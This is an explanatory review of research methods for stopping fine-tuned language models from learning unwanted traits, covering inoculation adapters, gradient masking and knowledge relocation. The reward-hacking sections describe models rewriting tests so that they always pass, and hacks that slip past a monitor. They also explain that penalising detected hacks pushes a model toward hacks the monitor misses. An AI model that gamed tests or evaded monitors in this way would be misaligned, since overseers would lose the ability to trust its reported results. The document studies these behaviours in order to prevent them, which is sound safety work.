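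Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction is not a general remedy, particularly when the training data is openly harmful. Their medical experiment shows only that subtraction can backfire, because they did not test projection there. Nadaf also intervened during training on bad advice, but used projection, and it did not backfire. Larger weights can cancel a fixed subtraction, whereas projection deletes whatever the weights add along the direction, however large.

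They also measured whether the persona helps to predict insecure code. Pushing the internal state towards the persona lowered the training loss, with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for random directions. This fits the idea that supplying the persona leaves less error. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, which means that much of the effect was not specific to insecure code.

Nadaf also tried removing the persona directions from the weight updates instead of the internal state. Broad misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Presumably the model could still use those directions, and training produced the same behaviour through other updates. These runs trained fewer of the model's weight matrices than his other experiments, so the two methods can't be compared exactly.

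### Supplying the trait with an adapter

Adding a fixed direction makes the same change at every token, so it imitates most traits only crudely. A small set of trained weights can imitate a trait more closely. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained such weights, which they called security vectors, on 100 harmful examples. They kept the weights attached and frozen while fine-tuning Llama 2 on other data, then detached them. This stopped the model from learning harmful behaviour from 1,000 further examples. In a mixed dataset, the model also learned facts about invented people about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

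The harmful and useful examples in that mixture were separate, so the security vectors could cancel the error on the harmful ones without cancelling it on the useful ones. Riché and colleagues use the same mechanism on a harder problem, in which every example shows both the desired and the undesired trait. They first train an inoculation adapter on data that show only the undesired trait. They then freeze it while training a new task adapter on the mixed data. The finished model keeps only the task adapter.

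The set-up they describe most fully pairs French, the desired trait, with emergent misalignment, the undesired one. GPT-4.1 translated about 5,000 pieces of dangerous advice on extreme sports into French. For the inoculation adapter, the researchers took 5,000 ordinary chat conversations and had Qwen3-32B rewrite the assistant's replies to be blatantly misaligned. They trained this adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rewritten conversations, froze it, and then trained the task adapter on the French sports advice. Because the frozen adapter already supplied the misalignment, the task adapter mainly had to learn French.

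With the inoculation adapter detached, the model was less misaligned on the 48 general questions from the insecure-code study than a model trained with inoculation prompting. Its answers contained a similar amount of French.

In most of the other set-ups, the adapter weakened the desired trait more. A comment under the accompanying post, *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, attributes this to the model learning the desired trait partly on condition that the undesired one is present. Detaching the adapter then removes some of both. In one control experiment that supports this explanation, a frozen adapter for an unrelated trait also weakened both traits somewhat, although it suppressed the undesired one much less than the right adapter did. A random adapter of the same size had no such effect.

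Riché and colleagues therefore designed two versions with gates, which can turn the frozen adapter down where it is not needed. If the adapter's two thin matrices are *A* and *B*, the gated adapter contributes

*B*(*g* ⊙ *Ah*), where *g* = σ(*Gh* + *c*)

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and σ turns each number into a factor between 0 and 1. The gate's weights, *G* and *c*, train alongside the task adapter at a learning rate 30 times higher. The complementary-gated version also multiplies the task adapter's signal by 1 − *g*, so the task adapter contributes less where the frozen adapter contributes more. In the French set-up, the gated version did about as well as the simple one, and the complementary-gated version did about as well as inoculation prompting.

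### The comparison over nine set-ups

The full comparison covers five model families and nine pairs of traits, all meant to generalise.

| Desired trait | Undesired trait | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Stating how confident it is | Poetic style | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Citing academic sources | Misalignment from medical advice | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Technical terms | Misalignment from financial advice | OLMo-2-32B |
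| French | Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B |
| French | Misalignment from sports advice | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Advertising products | Misalignment from sports advice | Qwen3-32B |
| French | Writing in a cipher | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Capital letters | Hate speech | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Capital letters | Sycophancy | Gemma-2-27B, before assistant training |

The researchers put every method on a common scale for each set-up and averaged the results. The three kinds of adapter formed the frontier, meaning no other method did better on one trait without doing worse on the other. The simple adapter suppressed the undesired trait most strongly but retained less of the desired trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The gated version retained about as much as preventative steering and suppressed more. The complementary-gated version retained about as much as ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data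 and suppressed about as much as preventative steering. CAFT fell behind the frontier, and the KL penalty did worst overall.

Riché and colleagues acknowledge that the averages hide large differences between set-ups, and that the confidence intervals are too wide to say how much better the adapters are than prompting or steering, if at all. They are also ranking their own method. They chose the trait pairs and tuned the training settings by hand so that ordinary fine-tuning would show both traits clearly. Three of the nine set-ups were deliberately hard for inoculation prompting, which lowers its average. Entering three versions of one method also gives it more chances to reach the frontier.

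Other choices favoured the competing methods. The researchers tried three prompts each for prompting and steering in the four misalignment set-ups, and three strengths for the KL penalty in all nine set-ups, and kept the best result for each method. But they used the first inoculation adapter they trained for each set-up.

CAFT's result is harder to interpret because Riché and colleagues changed how it finds directions. They compared the original model with and without the inoculation adapter, whereas the original method uses a model fine-tuned on the task. This should have made the unwanted directions easier to identify, because the inoculation adapter shows only the undesired trait. But they also had a language model select the directions, which Casademunt and colleagues had found worked less well than human judgement. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how CAFT would perform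 if a careful interpretability team applied it.

### A cipher the model cannot write on request

Inoculation prompting depends on the model being able to show the undesired trait when asked. The cipher set-up removes that possibility. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word forward seven places in the alphabet, the second eight, and so on, returning to zero after a shift of 20. The French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". Llama-3.1-70B could not apply the cipher reliably even with the rule in its prompt.

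The researchers trained it on 50,000 answers in encoded French. The desired trait was answering in French, encoded or not, and the undesired trait was writing coherent encoded answers. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With any of the three kinds of inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French, even though this training included no unencoded French, and it did not reliably learn the cipher. The frozen adapter had already learned to encode text, so the task adapter mainly had French left to learn.

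Ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the cipher well either. On a scale up to 1, the decoded French scored close to 0 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and just over 0.20 after 50,000. The adapters therefore blocked an ability that was only beginning to appear, and the experiment does not show whether they would block one that the model learns thoroughly.

All three kinds of adapter also worked in the hate-speech set-up, where the model refused to follow the inoculation prompt. In the set-up with an untrained assistant, only the adapters suppressed sycophancy, and only partly. Preventative steering worked with the cipher and hate speech but failed with the untrained assistant.

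### Searching for accidental triggers

After training with an inoculation prompt, a model can still show the undesired trait when a prompt uses similar wording, as happened with requests for truthfulness. A frozen adapter should avoid this problem because the training prompts stay ordinary and users cannot attach the adapter.

Riché and colleagues tested this in the three set-ups where inoculation prompting had left strong triggers. They used system prompts that denied the trait, copied the inoculation prompt's structure, shared a keyword with it or mentioned the training subject. One was "You work at an adventure sports retailer helping customers choose equipment." They also ran each prompt on the original model. If a prompt raises misalignment by 10 percentage points in the trained model and by 8 in the original, training accounts for only 2 points.

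With the simple adapter, they found no triggers added by training in these set-ups. The gated adapter left a few weak ones, and the complementary-gated adapter left several clear ones, though weaker than those from inoculation prompting. So the adapters that retained more of the desired trait also left more triggers. In another set-up, the simple adapter may have slightly strengthened a tendency to write poetically when the prompt mentioned creative writing.

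Riché and colleagues searched for triggers they had not thought of. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 try to provoke harm in 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several models, then pooled the 50 most effective user messages from each model. These messages did not raise misalignment significantly above the original model's rate in models trained with the simple or gated adapter. They describe this as weak evidence that few triggers remain.

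A prompt that directly asks for the undesired trait can still produce it, and more strongly than in a model trained on clean data. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning weakens refusals whichever method is used. Nobody has studied inoculation adapters in reinforcement learning. There, the model produces its own training outputs, so the frozen adapter would also change what the model learns from, by making it show the undesired trait in those outputs.

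### Someone has to recognise the trait

All three methods require someone to name the undesired trait and then find a direction or data for it. Preventative steering also requires the original model to show the trait under some prompt. In the three hard set-ups, Riché and colleagues got too few suitable answers from the usual procedure, so they used the pairs that differed most instead.

An inoculation adapter needs data that show the undesired trait and nothing else worth learning. For the model without assistant training, the researchers first trained a temporary adapter to follow instructions, so that the inoculation adapter wouldn't learn that skill along with the sycophancy. The subject of the data matters less, since adapters trained on unrelated conversations worked about as well as adapters trained on the same prompts as the task. The garden centre's owner could therefore have a language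 model write a few thousand flattering replies about films or football, containing no Latin names, and train an adapter for agreeableness on them.

CAFT requires less advance knowledge, because its candidate directions come from the fine-tuning itself. An owner who didn't know what was wrong with the letters might find out from a direction that was most active when the assistant gave in to a customer. He would still have to notice the pattern in the passages and decide he didn't want it, and a direction that mixed agreement with ordinary politeness could easily look harmless.

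## Gradient masks: confining unwanted knowledge to removable weights

Gradient masks create the removable part of the network during the main training, whereas an inoculation adapter has to be trained separately beforehand. The developer reserves some of the network's weights, allows examples labelled as unwanted to update only those weights, and deletes the reserved weights after training. Researchers first used this method to remove knowledge, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon, and have more recently tried it on reward hacking.

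### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the general method. In ordinary training, the error on each example flows backwards through the whole network and gives every weight a gradient. Gradient routing multiplies this backward flow by a mask, a set of numbers, usually 0 or 1, that the developer chooses for each example. The model still uses all its weights to make a prediction, but each example changes only the weights whose gradients its mask doesn't set to zero.

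In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights and applied a mask whenever the next word was "California". At 13 layers, the mask let the gradient pass through only one number in the model's internal state. That number also became linked to words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which had no mask. They call it absorption when masks on a narrow set of examples also confine what the model learns from related ones.

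Researchers tested removal on a model with 700 million weights by routing the updates from 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a reserved set of weights. They then deleted those weights, trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage, and tried to restore the deleted knowledge by training on two texts about hazardous biology. The loss on such texts was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. The increase on hazardous biology texts was 0.171 when they excluded the 20 words from the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

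### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, apply the mask directly to the weights' gradients. The original method instead blocks the backward flow, which also disturbs the gradients of weights that should train normally and still lets unwanted examples change some weights outside the reserved area.

Let *F* be the reserved weights, *R* all the others, *L*(*R*, *F*) the loss and η the learning rate. In simplified form, selective gradient masking uses these updates:

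| Example | Update to *R* | Update to *F* |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unwanted | none | *F* − η ∂*L*(*R*, *F*)/∂*F* |
| Unlabelled | *R* − η ∂*L*(*R*, *F*)/∂*R* | *F* − η ∂*L*(*R*, *F*)/∂*F* |
| Labelled wanted | *R* − η ∂*L*(*R*, 0)/∂*R* | none |

After training, the developer sets *F* to zero. The last row already uses *F* = 0 during training, so that the rest of the network learns to work without the reserved weights. In the two-feature example, the developer had to know which weight carried the undesired feature, whereas here the developer labels examples and training gives the reserved weights their function.

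The researchers first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish. They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The topic labels came from Wikipedia's own classifier, which made some errors. Articles on other topics, such as medicine, also contain some biology.

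### Masking compared with filtering

For the Wikipedia model, the researchers compared masking with two filters, one that removed biology articles and one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They measured each loss of ability by how much less compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well. On biology, this was 99% less with masking and 95–96% less with the filters, so every method removed most of the model's knowledge of biology. The table shows the same measure for other subjects, and the number of training steps that restored the model's biology to an ordinary model's level.

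| Method | Lost on medicine, chemistry and environment | Lost on culture, geography and history | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Filter out related subjects too | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The negative figures are gains, which the filtered models made because they used the same amount of computing to train on fewer subjects. Masking preserved more knowledge of the related subjects than the stricter filter did, but it was the only method that made the model worse at general subjects.

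Masking was about as hard to undo as filtering, and both were far harder to undo than representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal state on unwanted text. The RMU model relearned biology in 50 steps. A generally weaker model might relearn anything more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues also compared the masked model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at a similar level of general ability. The masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the one trained with the weaker filter, but it relearned faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

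The main reason to prefer masking to filtering is that labels can be wrong. When the researchers deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled, filtering quickly became less effective, while masking still removed most of the Spanish. However, with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model's English was worse, about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of its training. If the labels cover every unwanted example, filtering removes the unwanted knowledge equally well and usually does less harm to the model's other knowledge.

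### Why unlabelled examples end up in the reserved weights

Deleting the reserved weights removes most of the Spanish learned from unlabelled stories, even though those stories can change every weight in the network. This is probably because the reserved weights also help predict the unlabelled stories. Once they have learned Spanish from the labelled stories, they leave little error for the other weights to reduce.

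Suppose the strength of a trait is *r* + *s*, where *r* is an ordinary weight and *s* a reserved one. Both start at zero, and the unwanted examples have a target of 1. If the labels miss 20% of these examples, the missed examples change both weights and the rest change only *s*. Training ends with *s* = 0.83 and *r* = 0.17, so deleting *s* leaves 0.17 of the trait. If a filter removes the labelled examples instead, the model trains only on the missed ones, and enough training brings *r* to 1.

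Deeper networks can give the reserved weights a larger advantage, because stronger paths receive larger updates. If each path has two weights in sequence and all four weights start at 0.1, only about 0.025 of the trait remains after the deletion.

Cloud and colleagues also tested a design in which a story used either the reserved part or the ordinary part, never both, and found no absorption. This fits the explanation, because the reserved part could not reduce the error on unlabelled stories.

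Shilov and colleagues measure how much Spanish knowledge remains after the deletion by finding how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the masked model's loss on Spanish. Leakage is that number divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked model's training data. By this definition, leakage with filtering is 100%. In one run, the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens, 20% of the total. After the deletion, the masked model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 0.7%.

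Leakage in the 64-million-weight model stayed between 0.5% and 2% when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish. Leakage was lower in larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest model in this comparison was tiny by current standards.

The researchers also took a model trained with correct labels, computed its gradients on new stories without masks, and divided the size of each gradient by the size of the weights. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the others, as expected from absorption. But the ordinary weights received only slightly smaller gradients from Spanish than from English, so gradient size cannot fully explain the low leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients matters too.

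### When the two parts depend on each other

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) wanted to stop models from memorising texts that occur many times in the training data. They found two problems with a simple form of masking, in which repeated texts change only the reserved neurons and all other texts change only the general ones. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated texts, and the model became worse at predicting new text. Deleting the reserved neurons made its predictions worse still, because the general neurons had adapted to their presence.

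Selective gradient masking addresses the second problem by training on some wanted examples with *F* = 0. The first problem remains, because *R* learns nothing from the ordinary English in a biology article.

Memorisation sinks instead give each repeated text its own set of neurons, which switch on whenever it appears, while shared neurons learn from every text. The shared neurons build up what many texts have in common. The exact wording of one text tends to fade from them as the model trains on others, but it stays in that text's own neurons because they are switched off for the rest of the data. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. Deleting the text-specific neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and new texts, and the models predicted new text as well as an ordinary model.

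This design probably would not remove the agreeableness from the garden centre's letters. Thousands of letters show the same habit, so training on them would strengthen that habit in the shared neurons, just as it strengthens ordinary grammar.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Both designs apply while a model is first learning the knowledge. Jin, Ma and colleagues (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, 2026) instead try to move hazardous knowledge that a trained model already has. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

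In every layer, the researchers copy the eight experts that hazardous texts activate most relative to ordinary texts, and they weaken the originals. During further training, hazardous texts change only the copies, while ordinary texts change only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Additional losses train the router to send hazardous text to the copies. The researchers then delete the copies and apply a light form of RMU to the remaining model.

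For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. The score on the MMLU exam fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Putting the copies back raised the biology score to 80.8%, so they held much of the knowledge. But RMU accounts for much of the initial removal, since deleting the copies without RMU left the biology score at 62.9%, while RMU on the original model lowered it to 41.6%.

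The benefit of relocation is clearer after further training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science parts. The model treated only with RMU returned to 78.8% on the biology test, whereas the relocated model rose only to 42.8%. The researchers got this lower figure by fine-tuning with the copies attached and deleting them afterwards. Someone who downloads the public model does not have the copies, and when the researchers fine-tuned without them, the model reached 63.0%. That is still better than RMU alone, but much of the protection against further training depends on the developer doing that training before release.

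### The order of earlier training

The way a model first learns two things may affect how hard they are to separate later. In the string-copying experiment by Bruijns and colleagues, refusal spread between tasks that a network had learned together. Further tests showed that fine-tuning had built the refusal on the machinery already used for the tasks. The researchers copied parts of a network's internal state from a prompt for the refused task into a prompt for the other task. In the networks with shared machinery, changing the input that had served both tasks was enough to cause a refusal.

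Their second experiment is closer to the question of good and bad behaviour. The networks learned to write short profiles of people, subject to rules such as "anyone called Bob is a builder". For some networks, 40% of the profiles broke the rules throughout training, while for others the share rose from 5% to 80%. The researchers then fine-tuned all the networks on profiles that followed the rules.

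Afterwards, both groups almost never broke a rule when writing freely. But when a prompt specifically called for a rule, the networks trained on a constant mixture assigned more probability than the others to answers that broke it. The other networks, which had learned mostly from correct profiles at first, relied more on a single early layer to check whether a rule applied.

These experiments suggest that a developer could make two traits easier to separate by training on them at different times. However, the networks were very small, and a language model learns thousands of overlapping skills. Bruijns and colleagues cite evidence that large models also represent skills in similar places when they learn them at similar times, but the effect on fine-tuning is unknown. The garden centre's owner could not use this method because his model's earlier training is finished.

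### Masks for reward hacking

Knowledge is relatively easy to label because it appears in particular texts, and a model that never learns it cannot use it. Reward hacking, by contrast, is a tendency. A model may already know how to write a test that always passes, and training changes how often it writes one. Deleting weights would therefore have to remove the tendency to cheat, even if the ability remains.

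Cloud and colleagues had already tried something similar with an agent meant to walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost on a small grid. The trainer could see which one the agent reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which episodes these were. With ordinary rewards, the agent avoided the ghost when the trainer could see the outcome and otherwise walked to whichever was nearer. With gradient routing, one part of the network learned to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts, so the researchers could keep only the diamond part. With 5% of the squares observed, the resulting agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with 30% observed.

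In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply masks to reward hacking in language models. They add two sets of new neurons, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter, and keep both attached while the model produces its training answers. A monitor then checks the answers for cheating. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength, and the others update both. The researchers delete the forget adapter after training.

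With masks, the monitor does not affect the reward, so a model earns no more by evading it. If detected hacks were penalised instead, the model could earn more by switching to a hack that the monitor misses.

The researchers also changed how GRPO computes advantages by leaving flagged hacks out of the average reward. Suppose three flagged hacks and two honest solutions earn 1, and three failures earn 0. The ordinary average is 0.625, which gives an honest solution +0.375 and a failure −0.625 before division by the standard deviation. Without the hacks, the average is 0.4, which gives +0.6 and −0.4. The advantages that affect the retain adapter now add up to zero, and successful hacks no longer lower the advantages of honest solutions.

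They tested this on Qwen3-8B in the number game that Khalifa and colleagues used. The monitor detected only one hack, in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes. With a reward penalty, the model stopped using that hack, but in about 26% of its answers it removed the test's rule against using the same number more than once. With masks, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers while both adapters were attached. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero. In a version of the game with no opportunity to cheat, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

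When the researchers deleted the forget adapter after training without masks, the model still cheated in about 22% of its answers, so deletion alone does not explain the result. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating less than masks did, and models trained with them solved fewer problems. But inoculation prompting did as well as masking in a variant where only half of the prompts allowed cheating.

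This experiment is weak evidence that masks absorb hacks the monitor cannot detect, because the model mostly used the detectable hack even without any intervention. Better evidence comes from six simple tasks with SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra reward for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". After ordinary training, the model often used "indeed" and "actually", while a penalty led it to use "indeed" consistently. In all six tasks, masks prevented the model from exploiting hacks the monitor could not detect.

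The method needs additional training as well as a monitor. In the number game, Ward and colleagues also trained the retain adapter by itself on programming problems that offered no way to cheat, so that it would work without the forget adapter. In the six simple tasks, they instead trained it on the original task, with a penalty for detected hacks.

Gradient masks were also used in supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on coding sessions by stronger models. Some of these sessions contained reward hacking. After the removable weights were deleted, the model never cheated, even with prompts meant to encourage cheating, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Masks can therefore remove at least one disposition, but there is much less evidence that they remove dispositions than that they remove knowledge. The experiment also doesn't show whether masks would remove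 the broader misalignment that sometimes comes with reward hacking.

### Two traits in the same example

In all the reward-hacking experiments, some answers were honest, and the retain adapter could learn the task from them. The garden centre's letters are harder to separate because almost every one contains both Latin names and agreement. If the owner labels a whole letter as unwanted, both traits go into the reserved weights and are deleted with them. If he leaves it unlabelled, training on it can strengthen both traits in the weights he keeps.

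He could instead label individual words, as Cloud and colleagues did with "California" and the virology terms. A phrase such as "you're quite right" would change only the reserved weights, while *Lavandula angustifolia* could change the others. Absorption might also confine some forms of agreement he had not labelled to the reserved weights. But if the employee agreed by leaving out a correction, the letter contains no word for him to label.
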